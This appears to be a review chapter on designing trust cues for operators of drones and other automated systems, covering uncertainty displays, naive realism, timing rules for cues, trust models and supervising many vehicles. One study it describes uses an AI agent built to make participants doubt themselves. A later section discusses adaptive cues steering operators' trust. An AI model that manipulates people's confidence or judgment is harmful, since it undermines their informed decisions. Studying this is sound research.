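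### Uncertainty contours for underwater vehicles

Uncertainty may vary from place to place, as on a seabed chart that is accurate only where a vehicle has taken measurements. *Perceiving uncertainty (2026)*, a study from Western Sydney University, used depth data from field trials of prototype underwater vehicles. The researchers modelled the uncertainty in the data with Gaussian processes, a statistical method that estimates values between measured points and how far off each estimate could be, and drew the uncertainty as contours on a flat map. Eighteen participants completed 108 trials in which they drew a path across the map while avoiding marine dangers.

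The researchers varied the contours and the variance setting of the statistical model and measured how often people redrew their paths. The contour setting lowered redraw rates, with a modest U-shaped relationship. The variance setting had an inverted U-shaped effect, which the researchers interpret as a sign that moderate values reduce ambiguity and improve performance.

That interpretation is hard to assess. The inverted U means that people redrew paths most at moderate values, but a redrawn path may mean either that the map confused someone or that it helped them notice a mistake. The safety of the final paths would be easier to interpret. The experiment also included an AI agent that tried to make participants doubt their performance, shown with a face at one of three levels of realism. The agent's appearance affected their trust, so the study did not examine the contours in isolation.

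The researchers call this an exploratory pilot, and with 18 participants it is too small to justify a design rule, though it can help designers choose settings to test. The contours also showed uncertainty about the seabed rather than about an aid's advice. A designer could show the aid's record in the same way, by shading the parts of a map where the aid has often been wrong, but operators might mistake the shading for a hazard.

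### Why operators may prefer the worse display

Asking operators which drawing they like is a poor way to choose one. *Naive Realism* (Smallman and St. John, 2005) describes a series of studies for the US Navy in which people preferred realistic displays and expected to do better with them, but did worse. Smallman and St. John tested small three-dimensional pictures of ships and aircraft against flat military symbols in naming, memory and search tasks. Participants preferred the pictures but consistently identified objects better with the symbols.

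They give three reasons. Real aircraft look much alike, and so do accurate pictures of them, whereas the symbols are designed to look different from one another. A realistic picture also uses one visual feature to represent several facts, so an aircraft flying level to the southeast can look as if it is heading the same way as one descending to the east. Finally, the viewer has to work out how much of an icon's size and shape comes from the object and how much from the viewpoint.

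Smallman and St. John attribute the preference to naive realism, a misplaced faith in people's ability to extract information from realistic displays. Seeing feels easy, accurate and complete, so people expect a lifelike picture to be easy to use. But perception relies on assumptions that can fail. In a perspective view, for example, people tend to underestimate distances towards the back of the scene. A drone operator looking at a realistic view of a distant mast behind the route might therefore underestimate the gap between the mast and the route. Showing the gap as a number, such as "30 metres", is much less attractive but avoids this error.

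The same thing happened with displays of time. Participants monitoring a busy naval situation often missed changes and overestimated their ability to spot them. A table listing important changes cut response times by up to 80% and eliminated misses, though users had underestimated how much it would help. An instant replay tool, which many participants and human factors colleagues had expected to be useful, was worse than no tool. People missed new changes while watching old ones.

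These experiments give strong reason not to rely on preference, but the researchers were partly testing their own designs, including the table. A later article on the theory, *Naïve Realism (2011)*, reports numerous evaluations in which more realism often impaired performance. Smallman and St. John accept some exceptions. Firefighters need to train with realistic smoke and noise, and users may reasonably want realism because they fear that a designer will remove something they need.

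People can also prefer the display they perform best with. Smallman and colleagues designed "Symbicons", which combine symbols and icons. Each keeps a simplified outline of the aircraft and exaggerates important features, such as its heading. People identified Symbicons faster and more accurately than realistic icons, and liked them. Kay and colleagues found a milder conflict between preference and performance. Users found the probability curves more attractive than the dots, but the curves were only slightly less precise, so the researchers recommended either.

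Smallman and St. John also suggest warning users about errors they are likely to make. Their example of a poor warning is the message on car mirrors that objects are closer than they appear, which leaves out how much closer they are and what the driver should do. A trust cue that reads "Aid less reliable in fog" has the same weakness.

### Drawing a trend

Most displays show current values, so operators have to remember earlier ones to tell whether something is getting worse. *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems* (Cook and Smallman, 2013) reports that drone operators wrote starting values on their screens with dry-erase markers to compare them with later readings.

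Smallman and Cook (2013) propose a symbol for this purpose, the Trendicon, in *Proactive Supervisory Decision Support from Trend-Based Monitoring of Autonomous and Automated Systems*. They designed it for industrial plants. A bar shows how far a value is above or below normal, a triangle shows which way it is moving, and a bold outline means it is getting worse. The fill stays grey until the value reaches an alarm level, then turns yellow or red. An operator can compare several Trendicons at a glance and open the underlying graph when one looks wrong.

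A Trendicon showing an aid's confidence would distinguish 70% and falling from 70% and rising, as McGuirl and Sarter's trend display did for icing. It would take less space than a graph but show less history. Smallman and Cook report experiments on Symbicons but none on Trendicons, so the case for Trendicons rests on the problems with existing displays. A trend also requires repeated estimates, so a Trendicon would not work for the drone aid if it classifies each route only once before takeoff.

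### Always visible or on request

Cook and Smallman interviewed 27 experts on unmanned systems to plan displays for future supervisors. They asked eight Air Force trainers what they would need to know about a problem that automation had detected, and how quickly. The trainers wanted the problem's general type and severity to be available immediately, but were willing to look up details, such as exactly how long the problem had lasted and would continue. Because of the research on naive realism, Cook and Smallman did not ask the experts which designs they liked.

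This is a sensible starting point, but it relies on trainers predicting how they would behave with systems that did not yet exist. People who overestimate their ability to notice changes may also overestimate how often they will open a second screen. Nothing on the Royal Majesty's console gave the officers a reason to check the Loran-C position. A display that provides information on request therefore needs a visible sign that there is something worth requesting.

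The visible part should also separate cases that call for different actions. Pilots of the MQ-9 Reaper, a large military drone, get an alert when the aircraft is not close to its assigned altitude. Cook and Smallman explain that an aircraft in one flight mode will correct this by itself, while an aircraft whose speed lever is not fully forward will not. The alert is the same for both, so the pilot has to consult other displays to tell which case applies. The system already has the information needed to draw the two cases differently.

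The survey drones' display should show the doubt about the classification on every foggy route, but it can keep the 20 results that the doubt is based on one click away. Whether the cue should appear on clear routes is a question of timing.

### Three cues in a dogfight display

Taylor's helmet display for simulated dogfights combines many of these choices. The pilot handles other tasks while the automation flies, and can take over at any time. The display, built in virtual reality, has a ring that is orange when the automation is flying and green when the pilot is. Its three cues cover the situation, the automation's performance and the pilot's safety.

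**The situation indicator** has the letters O, N and D, for offensive, neutral and defensive, and a pointer that shows the automation's current assessment and its trend. This was the cue pilots found useful. It probably helped that it has only three states and uses categories pilots already know. They can also compare it with what they see outside. If the pointer is on O while an enemy is behind the aircraft, the automation's assessment is wrong.

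**The win estimate** is a short line of text such as "W30: 75", which means a 75% chance of winning in the next 30 seconds. Like SOL on the Royal Majesty, the label takes up little space but means nothing to someone who has not learned it. The estimate also omits the chance of losing, so a 20% chance of winning within 30 seconds could mean that the aircraft is about to lose, or that the fight is even and will last several minutes. Showing both chances would let the pilot tell these cases apart.

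The estimate is hard to supply, partly because the separate assessor based it on how the automation had performed in similar situations. Someone has to decide which fights count as similar, and a narrow definition leaves few to learn from. Even with 100 comparable fights, an estimate of 75% has a margin of error of about eight points either way. If a pilot takes over, nobody learns whether the automation would have won. Taylor also found that the display depended heavily on the companies that supplied the automation, whose systems did not all produce equivalent data. An outside assessor can be more independent, but the flying software has access to its own planned actions, which is a good reason to combine the two, as Taylor suggests.

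**The manoeuvre warning** shows the direction and strength of a turn a few seconds before the automation makes it. A symbol moves around the display to show the direction, and a voice warns the pilot if the expected acceleration exceeds a threshold. Hard turns press pilots into their seats and can injure them or make them lose consciousness, so sound is a good choice because the warning has to reach a pilot who is busy with another task. The warning was not fully working when the pilots evaluated it. Taylor expected it to be more useful in real flight, because a virtual reality headset can't reproduce the forces of a turn.

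The designers had to make the displayed values change more slowly, because a number that changes several times a second is unreadable. A pointer that flickers between N and D may also make good automation look indecisive.

Smoothing a displayed value also delays bad news. Suppose software estimates the chance of winning five times a second, and each time the display moves a tenth of the way from its old value to the new estimate. If the estimates vary randomly with a standard deviation of 10 points, the displayed value will have a standard deviation of only about 2.3 points. But if the true chance suddenly drops from 75% to 25%, the display will still show 42% two seconds later. The designer could smooth small changes and show large drops at once, but some of those drops would be false alarms.

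Taylor's early findings are pilots' opinions, and the research on naive realism gives reason to treat them cautiously. The findings show which cues pilots understood and wanted, but not whether the cues led pilots to take over at the right moments.

### Two drawings of one fog warning

A survey drone operator needs to know that the decision aid was right on 11 of the last 20 foggy routes. One design displays the text "Fog: aid right on 11 of last 20" at the side of the screen. The other fades and blurs the route's line on the map.

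The text is exact and clearly about the aid, but the operator may overlook it because the word "safe" is larger, comes first and is enough to finish the task. After a few weeks the text will be familiar, and the operator may stop reading it and miss a change from 11 to 6.

The blurred line is hard to overlook, because the operator has to look at the route. But the operator may think that the drone's position is uncertain, that the fog covers only the blurred stretch, or that the route is dangerous. A faded line could even suggest that the route is unimportant. The operator also can't tell from the blur whether the aid's chance of being right is above or below 67%.

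Misreading a trust cue can waste more time than overlooking it. Suppose that 10 of every 25 foggy routes are unsafe. An operator who judges a foggy route alone loses an average of 20 minutes, from five minutes' work and a 25% chance of wasting an hour. An operator who overlooks a text warning and accepts the classification loses an average of 27 minutes. One who thinks a blur means danger and cancels the flight without checking loses an average of 36 minutes, because 60% of those flights would have been safe. Over 10 routes, overlooking the text would waste 70 minutes more than judging alone, and misreading the blur would waste 160 more.

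The instruction "Judge this route yourself" would be harder to misunderstand than either drawing, but the aid is right on 55% of foggy routes, so the instruction would later look unnecessary more than half the time. Kay and colleagues describe an experiment by Joslyn and LeClerc in which people decided whether to salt roads before a possible frost. Those who saw probabilities made better decisions than those who were only told the best choice. Kay and colleagues suggest that people lose faith in advice after it leads them to take a few needless precautions. An operator who has seen "11 of 20" expects the aid to be right about half the time, so they have less reason to be surprised when it is right.

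A better drawing would leave the route's line unchanged and alter the label that shows the classification. In fog, the label's border could become dashed, and a row of 20 dots inside it, 11 filled and nine hollow, could show the aid's record directly under the word "safe". The operator would see the record while reading the aid's answer, and could count the dots when the decision was close. Operators would still need training on what the dashes mean, because a dashed border doesn't show whether the doubt is about the aid or the weather.

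## When should a trust cue appear?

A trust cue can stay visible permanently, appear when the situation changes, or appear when the operator's behaviour suggests a mistake. In the survey drone example, showing a cue on all 100 routes adds at most five right answers, all on foggy routes. Showing it only on the 25 foggy routes can add the same five with a quarter of the interruptions. If each cue takes five seconds to read, the operator spends about two minutes on cues per 100 routes instead of more than eight.

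### What each timing depends on

A permanent cue needs no trigger, so it can't fail to appear. But operators may stop reading it, and *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* notes that monitoring cues continually can increase workload.

A situation-triggered cue appears when a change in conditions, such as fog coming in, affects the aid's performance. The warning of hard turns in Taylor's dogfight display was timed this way. Such a cue requires a way to detect the change, and it interrupts operators who have already adjusted. Suppose an operator already judges 15 of the 25 foggy routes alone, and so gets three of the five extra right answers. A cue on every foggy route gains the last two with 25 interruptions. A behaviour-triggered cue, which appears only when the operator accepts the aid's answer in fog, gains the same two with ten interruptions.

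A cue triggered by the operator's behaviour requires a choice that software can detect. The officers of the Royal Majesty relied on their map without pressing anything, so nothing would have triggered such a cue. A cue triggered by the situation would have been easy to build, because the GPS receiver already marked its positions as invalid.

When a triggered cue is absent, either nothing is wrong or the trigger has failed. On the drone display, the dashed border that marks doubtful classifications should appear only on foggy routes. But the age of the weather forecast should always be visible, because an old forecast could keep the border from appearing.

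### Okamura and Yamada's detection rule

Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*, propose a rule for detecting overtrust and undertrust while a person works. It applies when someone repeatedly chooses between relying on an aid and doing the task by hand, and it uses three probabilities:

- *a*, the aid's chance of success
- *h*, the operator's own chance of success
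- *t*, the operator's estimate of *a*, which stands for trust

Strictly, an operator overtrusts the aid whenever *t* is greater than *a*. But nobody can observe *t* during the work, and stopping to ask about it would be intrusive. Okamura and Yamada therefore bring in *h* and use narrower conditions:

- **Overtrust:** *t* > *h* and *h* > *a*. The operator expects the aid to do better, but the operator would do better.
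- **Undertrust:** *t* < *h* and *h* < *a*. The operator expects to do better, but the aid would do better.

The operator's choice then stands in for the comparison between *t* and *h*, since operators presumably choose whichever they think has the better chance of success, the aid or doing the task by hand. The designer has to estimate *a* and *h*, for example from the aid's sensors and algorithms, the difficulty of the task, and practice runs.

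Applied to the survey drones, the rule works like this:

| Weather | Aid's chance (*a*) | Operator's chance (*h*) | Operator's estimate of the aid (*t*) | Operator's choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 55% | 75% | 85% | Accept | Overtrust |
| Fog | 55% | 75% | 70% | Judge alone | No cue |
| Clear | 95% | 75% | 85% | Accept | No cue |
| Clear | 95% | 75% | 60% | Judge alone | Undertrust |

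An operator who estimates the aid's accuracy in fog at 70% is 15 points too high, but still judges the route without the aid, so the error does no harm. Under the rule, no cue appears for errors in trust that don't change the decision, which keeps the number of cues down.

When the rule detects overtrust or undertrust, the display shows a trust calibration cue, which prompts the operator to reconsider but contains no information about the aid. It takes more than one poor choice to trigger the cue. In the version Okamura and Yamada tested, the current choice and at least one of the previous two had to meet the same condition.

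That filters out occasional slips, but it depends on conditions lasting for a while. If fog affected one route in four at random, an operator who accepted everything would get a cue on only about 11 of the 25 foggy routes, because each of the others would follow two clear routes. Counting over the last three foggy routes would solve this.

Choices are an imperfect guide to trust because operators compare the aid with their own perceived ability, which may differ from *h*. An operator who knows that the aid is right on 95% of clear routes, but believes their own judgment is right on 98%, will judge alone. The rule will classify this as undertrust, even though the operator's trust in the aid is perfectly calibrated and their mistake is about their own ability.

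People also choose an aid because it is quick or saves effort. Okamura and Yamada suggest replacing the comparison of *a* and *h* with a comparison of expected utilities, where a choice with success probability *P* is worth

*P* × (value of success) + (1 − *P*) × (value of failure).

This would matter for the drones. Suppose that in light haze the aid is right 70% of the time and the operator 75%. Under the original rule, accepting the aid's answer is overtrust. But accepting it loses an average of 18 minutes (30% of an hour), while judging alone loses 20 (25% of an hour plus five minutes' work). Accepting is therefore the better choice, and a cue would be bad advice.

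### The pothole experiments

The first test of the rule appeared in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020), and Okamura describes it in more detail in his dissertation. Participants flew a simulated drone along a road and inspected checkpoints for potholes. At each checkpoint, they either used the drone's automatic inspection or examined a picture themselves. The automatic inspection was right 90% of the time in good weather, but only 50% once a thunderstorm began. An on-screen indicator always showed its current reliability. Participants never learned whether an inspection had been correct.

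One group saw only the indicator. Each of the other four groups also received one type of trust calibration cue when the software detected overtrust. The accuracy figures below cover both kinds of inspection.

| Cue | Inspected by hand, good weather | Inspected by hand, storm | Accuracy in storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Red warning triangle | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Tone falling from 400 to 250 Hz | 20% | 42% | 65% |
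| "This choice might not be a good idea" | 17% | 63% | 72% |
| Drone with an unhappy cartoon face | 20% | 37% | 62% |

In the storm, only the group with the written message inspected significantly more pictures by hand than the group without a cue. Okamura suggests that the word "choice" helped because it pointed to something the participant could do, while the other cues only signalled caution. The tone also had to be heard over the thunder and the drone.

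Accuracy was 12 percentage points higher with the written message. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, but the gain is close to what the extra inspections should have produced. Participants who inspected pictures themselves in the storm were right nearly 90% of the time, so each inspection they took over from the aid should have raised the chance of a correct answer by almost 40 points. With 41 more inspections in every 100, overall accuracy should have risen by about 15 points.

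A bigger worry is that the analysis covers 116 of the 194 participants. The other 78 accidentally flew the drone away from the checkpoints and ran out of time. Without them, the groups ranged from 18 to 29 people, so some groups may have lost more people than others.

The second experiment, with 70 participants, tested the written message in both directions. The weather changed twice, with eight inspections in each spell. The table shows how often participants inspected by hand.

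| Weather | Cue | First spell | Second spell | Third spell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, bad, good | No | 23% | 28% | 26% |
| Good, bad, good | Yes | 19% | 50% | 22% |
| Bad, good, bad | No | 46% | 32% | 63% |
| Bad, good, bad | Yes | 45% | 22% | 71% |

At the first change of weather, only the two groups with cues changed their behaviour significantly. Okamura and Yamada conclude that the cues corrected both overtrust and undertrust. However, they tested for changes within each group and did not compare the groups directly. In the second spell, the gap between the groups with and without cues is about twice its standard error for overtrust (28% against 50%) but less than one standard error for undertrust (32% against 22%). The evidence on undertrust is therefore weak, and there was also less to gain from correcting it. In a separate test with 32 people, manual inspection was right 83% of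 the time in good weather, against 88% for the aid, and 79% of the time in the storm, against 50% for the aid.

The last column shows that people can learn without cues. By the third spell, participants in the bad-good-bad sequence who never saw a cue were inspecting 63% of the pictures by hand. The cue may mainly have sped up this learning, which would still be valuable where the first few mistakes could be serious.

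Okamura and Yamada also conclude that adaptive cues work better than continuous transparency, but every group had the reliability indicator. The experiments show that adding prompts to this permanent display helped. They didn't test whether the detection rule chose the right moments, since no group received the same message at random times or simply when the storm began.

Still, the indicator did surprisingly little by itself. McGuirl and Sarter's pilots benefited from a permanent display of the aid's confidence, but they could also feel how the aircraft responded. The pothole inspectors had no such feedback. Okamura and Yamada describe this as a trap, because people need new evidence before they change their behaviour but often can't get it until they do. For example, an operator who always accepts the aid's answers never finds out how well they would do alone.

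Okamura also suggests that participants may have seen the indicator fall without working out what it meant for their next choice. He draws on de Visser and colleagues' taxonomy, which he describes as sorting cues partly by the stage of trust they support, from perception through comprehension, projection and decision to execution. In his third experiment, participants continuously steered a semi-autonomous drone instead of making separate inspections, and he reports that the method worked there too.

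### Cues for changes in the situation

In the 2022 MIT thesis *Situational Cueing for Trust Calibration in Automated Systems*, Forsey-Smerek tested cues that don't depend on the operator's choices. These situational trust cues appear when a change in the environment or task type significantly affects how much the operator should trust the system. They can therefore appear before the first mistake, whereas Okamura and Yamada's cue appears only after at least two poor choices.

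Sixty-four people tried the cues in person in a simulated mission operations task. They generally called the cues helpful but not required. They found cues less useful when they appeared too often, and Forsey-Smerek concludes that any type of cue needs appropriate timing to keep its effect on behaviour. The trial couldn't determine whether situational cues improve calibration because of limitations in how it was administered. A later analysis of participants' strategies found that individual biases and mistaken ideas about how the system worked significantly affected calibration. Even a well-timed cue may not help someone who misunderstands what the change means for the aid.

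The finding about frequency concerns people's opinions, but the drone example shows how an operator who loses interest in cues could benefit less from them. If needless cues on clear routes led the operator to ignore half of all cues, the gain would fall from five right answers to two and a half, even though the cue still appeared on every foggy route.

Announcing changes in conditions interrupts the operator less than marking every affected route when the conditions last, but can interrupt more when they change often. If fog covers 25 routes in a row, the operator needs one cue when it arrives and one when it lifts. If it affects one route in four at random, the weather changes about 37 times in 100 routes, while marking the foggy routes takes about 25 cues. Announcing only the changes also requires the operator to remember the last announcement. A prompt at the change, followed by a quiet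 mark for as long as the fog lasts, avoids this.

### Predicting whether a cue will help

Fukuchi and Yamada (2023), in *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*, object that Okamura and Yamada's rule counts only wrong choices and leaves out which tasks the person has seen the aid fail at and which cues they have already had. Their method, Pred-RC, uses a neural network to estimate the chance that the person will give the present task to the aid, once with a cue and once without. The software compares both estimates with the aid's chance of success, and shows the cue if it would bring the person's reliance sufficiently closer to that chance.

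In one case from the experiment, the aid had an 85% chance of success. The network predicted that the person would rely on it 66% of the time with a cue and 35% without. The cue would reduce the gap between predicted reliance and the aid's chance of success from about 50 points to 20, so the software showed it, and the person correctly chose the aid.

The task was to read distorted characters in 60 images, with help from an aid that was right on half of them. The cue was the aid's confidence. Fukuchi and Yamada trained the network on the choices of 151 people who had received cues at random, and it predicted up to 81.6% of choices correctly. They then tested Pred-RC on 52 other people. Having fewer cues made people worse at telling which images the aid could read when the cues appeared at random, but made little difference with Pred-RC.

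This gives better evidence than the pothole experiments on when to show a cue, because it includes randomly timed cues. But the comparison group came from the earlier training data, so the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two methods.

Fukuchi and Yamada also describe a failure in which one participant stopped using the aid after seeing it get three images wrong. The aid would have read the fifth image correctly, but the network still predicted a reliance of about 96% with or without a cue. It therefore showed no cue, and the participant missed the chance to use the aid. The aid was good at images with blue backgrounds, and Fukuchi and Yamada suspect that the network gave this feature too much weight and the participant's recent experience too little.

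A more basic limitation, which they acknowledge, is that Pred-RC doesn't account for how well the person would do alone. It is designed to make people rely on the aid as often as the aid succeeds. On the drone display, an operator who accepted 55% of the classifications in fog would meet that target but be right on 64% of foggy routes (0.55 × 55 + 0.45 × 75), compared with 75% for one who judged every route without the aid. Okamura and Yamada's rule has a better target, but Pred-RC has a better way to predict whether a cue will have any effect. A designer could combine them by predicting the operator's choice and showing the cue only if it would move that choice towards whichever is more likely to be right, the operator or the aid.

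### Estimating trust during the work

An operator's choice shows only which side of a threshold their trust lies on. A continuous estimate could reveal that trust was drifting before the drift led to a poor decision. Such an estimate might come from gaze, heart rate or brain activity, but Okamura and Yamada think the relationship between these measures and trust needs more research.

Another approach is to infer trust from what the operator has seen the system do. *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues, 2021) models how people learn from past cases when deciding whether to use an automated assistant for visual search on a drone display. The model's internal estimate of the assistant's reliability mirrored people's own ratings.

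Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, used a simpler equation:

next trust = *A* × present trust + *B* × recent performance + *G*.

Performance here means how the system has done recently compared with its longer record. The numbers *A*, *B* and *G* depend on whether performance is above or below expectation, so the model can represent people whose trust falls quickly and recovers slowly.

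Fifty-one people supervised a simulated group of robots searching for 30 survivors. They could spread the robots out to search faster or bring them together to detect survivors more reliably. They also reported whenever their trust rose or fell, and the simulation paused if they hadn't reported for 45 seconds. Williams and colleagues fitted the model to one session and tested it on the next.

The participants fell into three groups. About 59% were "ambivalent", responding similarly to good and bad performance, 33% were "pessimistic", losing trust faster than they gained it, and 8% were "optimistic". Separate models for each group had lower maximum errors than one model for everyone. For the pessimists and optimists, the group models also had lower maximum errors than models fitted to each person, probably because people behaved differently in the second session.

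The system would still need some self-reports, or another way to decide which group a new operator belongs to. The optimistic group has only about four people. For the pessimistic group, the fitted values of *B* are negative, which would mean that good performance lowers trust. More likely, the model fits the general drift of these people's reports without capturing the cause.

Underestimating an operator's trust can do more harm than overestimating it. Suppose the drone display prompts the operator in fog when their estimated trust is above 75%, and the estimate has a standard deviation of 10 points. An operator whose trust is really 85% gets no prompt 16% of the time, and then loses an average of seven minutes by accepting a poor classification. One whose trust is really 70% gets a needless prompt 31% of the time, which takes five seconds to read.

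With those figures, a prompt is worthwhile if there is more than about a 1% chance that the operator is about to accept the aid's answer. That means prompting on nearly every foggy route, which requires no estimate of trust. Estimating trust live becomes more useful when prompts are disruptive or operators start ignoring them, as may happen when one person divides attention among several vehicles.

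An error about the aid does more harm than an error about the operator's trust. If the software overestimated the aid's accuracy in fog at 80%, it would classify an operator who judged foggy routes without the aid as undertrusting it, and the prompt would discourage a correct choice. A permanent display could contain the same error, but it would not prompt the operator to reconsider each correct choice.

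### Do adaptive cues steer the operator?

A trust calibration cue appears only when the operator's choice differs from the software's, so in a task with two options it reveals the software's choice. Pred-RC goes further and selects information by its predicted effect on the person. Williams and colleagues hope that a future system will "guide the human supervisor's trust towards an appropriate equilibrium". One could reasonably object that the operator is no longer judging the aid, and that the dishonest designers *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* warns about could use the same methods.

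Okamura answers that the user always makes the final decision and is fully responsible for the outcome. In his design, separate software compares the user's choices with its own estimates and only suggests that they reconsider. Permanent displays and missing warnings also influence people, so a designer can't avoid influencing trust by refusing to use adaptive cues.

This reply is only partly convincing. The written message in the first pothole experiment was only a suggestion, yet participants who received it inspected by hand nearly three times as many pictures in the storm as those who did not. Having the final say gives operators little protection if they can't tell whether a prompt is justified. A fairer system would state the reason with the prompt, such as "aid right on 11 of last 20 foggy routes", and keep the aid's record available when there is no prompt. It would also log its warnings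 against overruling the aid and its warnings against accepting the aid's answers. If it often gave the first kind but almost never the second, the survey company could check whether the flight results justified the difference.

An operator who has come to expect a prompt after every doubtful choice may also take the absence of one as approval and stop checking. The officers of the Royal Majesty came to depend on the ship's position alarm in a similar way. Operators therefore need to know what the trigger cannot detect.

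## How do cues work when one person supervises many vehicles?

When one person supervises several vehicles, reading a cue about one takes time away from all the others. The operator may also need to trust some vehicles more than others, and a single fault can cause automation errors on all of them at once.

*Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010) reviews how divided attention affects operators. People respond more slowly and make more errors just after switching tasks, and they miss changes on parts of the screen they aren't watching. In an experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues (2009), participants watched video from an aerial and a ground vehicle and had to report whenever a target icon moved on a map. They missed most of the moves, especially those that happened as the ground vehicle stopped and its status bar flashed. An operator could miss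 a change in a trust cue in the same way, so the display should keep the change marked until the operator has looked at it.

### How many vehicles can one person supervise?

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call the number of robots that one person can operate effectively the fan-out. They estimate it from the neglect time, which is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention, and the interaction effort, which is roughly the time it takes to serve the robot:

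fan-out = neglect time / interaction effort + 1.

If an operator can leave each vehicle alone for 60 seconds and needs 15 seconds to serve it, the fan-out, or number of vehicles the operator can supervise, is 60/15 + 1 = 5. If reading trust cues adds five seconds to each visit, the fan-out drops to 60/20 + 1 = 4.

The formula overestimates how many robots one operator can supervise. Olsen and Goodrich point out that extra robots don't help if there are too few targets or the robots get in each other's way. The operator also has to remember what each robot was doing, so interaction effort grows with the number of robots.

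Interaction effort is hard to time because much of it is thinking. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, instead calculate it from the fan-out, the number of robots one person can keep going. For example, if robots can work alone for 60 seconds and one person can keep only four of them going, each visit must take 20 seconds. A designer could measure fan-out with and without a cue to find how much time the cue takes, including the time spent thinking about it.

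Trust affects neglect time. Olsen and Goodrich note that users who don't trust a robot intervene much sooner. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates the time a robot can work by itself from the time the operator thinks it can. The robot's ability sets the upper limit on fan-out, and achieved fan-out falls further below that limit as the gap between the two times grows. In the study, the two most common older models both overestimated fan-out.

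A cue that takes time to read can still let an operator supervise more vehicles if it lets the operator leave each one alone for longer. Suppose the vehicles can work alone for 60 seconds, but a wary operator returns to each one after 30 and spends 15 seconds there. That operator can supervise three vehicles (30/15 + 1). A cue that adds five seconds to each visit but shows that it is safe to wait the full 60 seconds raises the number to four (60/20 + 1). A cue that lengthens visits from 15 to 20 seconds leaves the number unchanged if it also lengthens the time between visits by a third.

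Too much trust also reduces the number of vehicles working. If the operator leaves each of five vehicles alone for 90 seconds when each can manage only 60, each is idle or in trouble for 30 of every 105 seconds, so on average only about 3.6 of the five are working.

Published limits on how many vehicles one person can supervise differ widely, mostly because the vehicles differ in how much they do by themselves. Chen and colleagues cite a study by Cummings and Guerlain (2007) in which people could redirect up to 16 missiles in flight before their performance dropped. *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments* (Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues, 2023) cites a limit of four for drones that a person actively controls.

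Hartzler and colleagues compared supervising four drones with supervising eight. Twenty-eight people used the drones to find tornado survivors in a simulated city and deliver supplies to them, while an aid suggested flight paths. The suggestions alternated between good and poor every three minutes. Participants found 91% of survivors with four drones and 83% with eight. However, the eight-drone missions also covered almost twice the area with the same number of survivors, so the search was harder.

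In a 12-minute mission, participants interacted with each drone about 8.6 times when they had four drones and 5.4 times when they had eight. Doubling the fleet therefore increased total interactions by only about a quarter, from about 34 to 43.

Participants still read about 81% of the sets of suggestions before responding, and neither their trust nor their responses differed between four and eight drones. Hartzler and colleagues think the workload was low enough to leave time for checking. The experiment therefore doesn't show how checking changes when operators are short of time.

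It did reveal a problem that gets worse with more vehicles. The aid planned each suggested path from the drone's position at the time and did not update it. If the operator accepted the suggestion later, the drone first flew back to where it had been. At 25 metres per second, a drone could travel 750 metres in half a minute. Because suggestions get older while the operator is busy elsewhere, the display should show how old each one is or withdraw it.

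### Separate trust and shared faults

Lee and See's idea of functionally specific trust applies to vehicles as well as to the parts of one system. An operator may have good reason to trust seven drones and doubt the eighth, but an average confidence figure hides the difference. If the aid is 95% likely to be right about each of seven routes and 55% likely to be right about the eighth, the average is 90%, which looks like a small weakness across all eight.

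Adding vehicles can also lower operators' trust in an aid that is no less reliable. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Ruff and colleagues (2002) in which people supervised one, two or four drones with the help of an aid. When the aid was 95% reliable, their trust in it fell as the number of drones rose, possibly because they saw more errors in total. If an aid has an independent 5% chance of error on each vehicle, an operator with one vehicle sees an error in 5% of rounds, while an operator with four sees at least one error in 19% of rounds. A record such as "right on 19 of the last 20" would put the errors in proportion better than a running list.

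The kind of error an alert makes can also affect work on the other vehicles. In research that Chen and colleagues review, people whose alerts often missed faults kept checking the system themselves and did worse on their other tasks. False alarms made people respond to alerts more slowly and less accurately, and in some experiments hurt performance on the other tasks at least as much as misses did. The alert threshold a designer sets for one drone therefore also affects how much attention the operator gives the rest of the fleet.

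Faults shared by several vehicles are harder to see. Suppose an aid classifies routes for eight drones, and each classification is wrong 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, three or more of the eight will be wrong in about 0.6% of rounds. If every error comes from the weather forecast that all eight classifications use, all eight will be wrong in 5% of rounds. Each drone's record would show the same 5% error rate in both cases.

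The eight matching "safe" labels would also all depend on the same input, as the map and the hourly plots did on the Royal Majesty, but the operator could easily take them for eight separate pieces of evidence. A display should therefore clearly show which vehicles share an input.

### Comparing plans on the IMPACT control station

IMPACT is a prototype control station that lets one person direct air, ground and sea-surface vehicles to defend a military base. In *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface*, Frost, Ruff and Behymer (2022) explain that the operator calls a "play", such as air surveillance of a building, and the automation plans how to carry it out. An agent recommends a vehicle based on travel time, fuel use and other factors. An algorithm plans a route that accounts for no-fly zones. Other software monitors the play and alerts the operator if, for example,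 the vehicle will arrive late.

Any of these can go wrong while the others work. For example, the route may be excellent but the vehicle a poor choice. A single confidence figure for the whole play would not show the operator which part to check.

Frost and colleagues report a study in which 24 people used the station's Task Manager, a window that lists the operator's tasks by priority. They rated it highly but wanted to see each task's progress without opening a pop-up. The redesign adds a bar under each task's icon, with one section per subtask that fills in when the subtask is complete. It also gives each task a colour that its plays share, so an operator can see why a moving vehicle was sent. Frost and colleagues had not yet tested the redesign. It shows progress rather than reliability, but it suggests that operators with many tasks would also want signs of uncertainty in the main window.

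*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016) used a similar job to test the transparency levels, which start with an agent's current status and add its reasoning, then its predictions. Participants gave orders to several kinds of unmanned vehicle, and for every mission an agent recommended a top plan and a secondary plan. Each participant worked with three levels of transparency.

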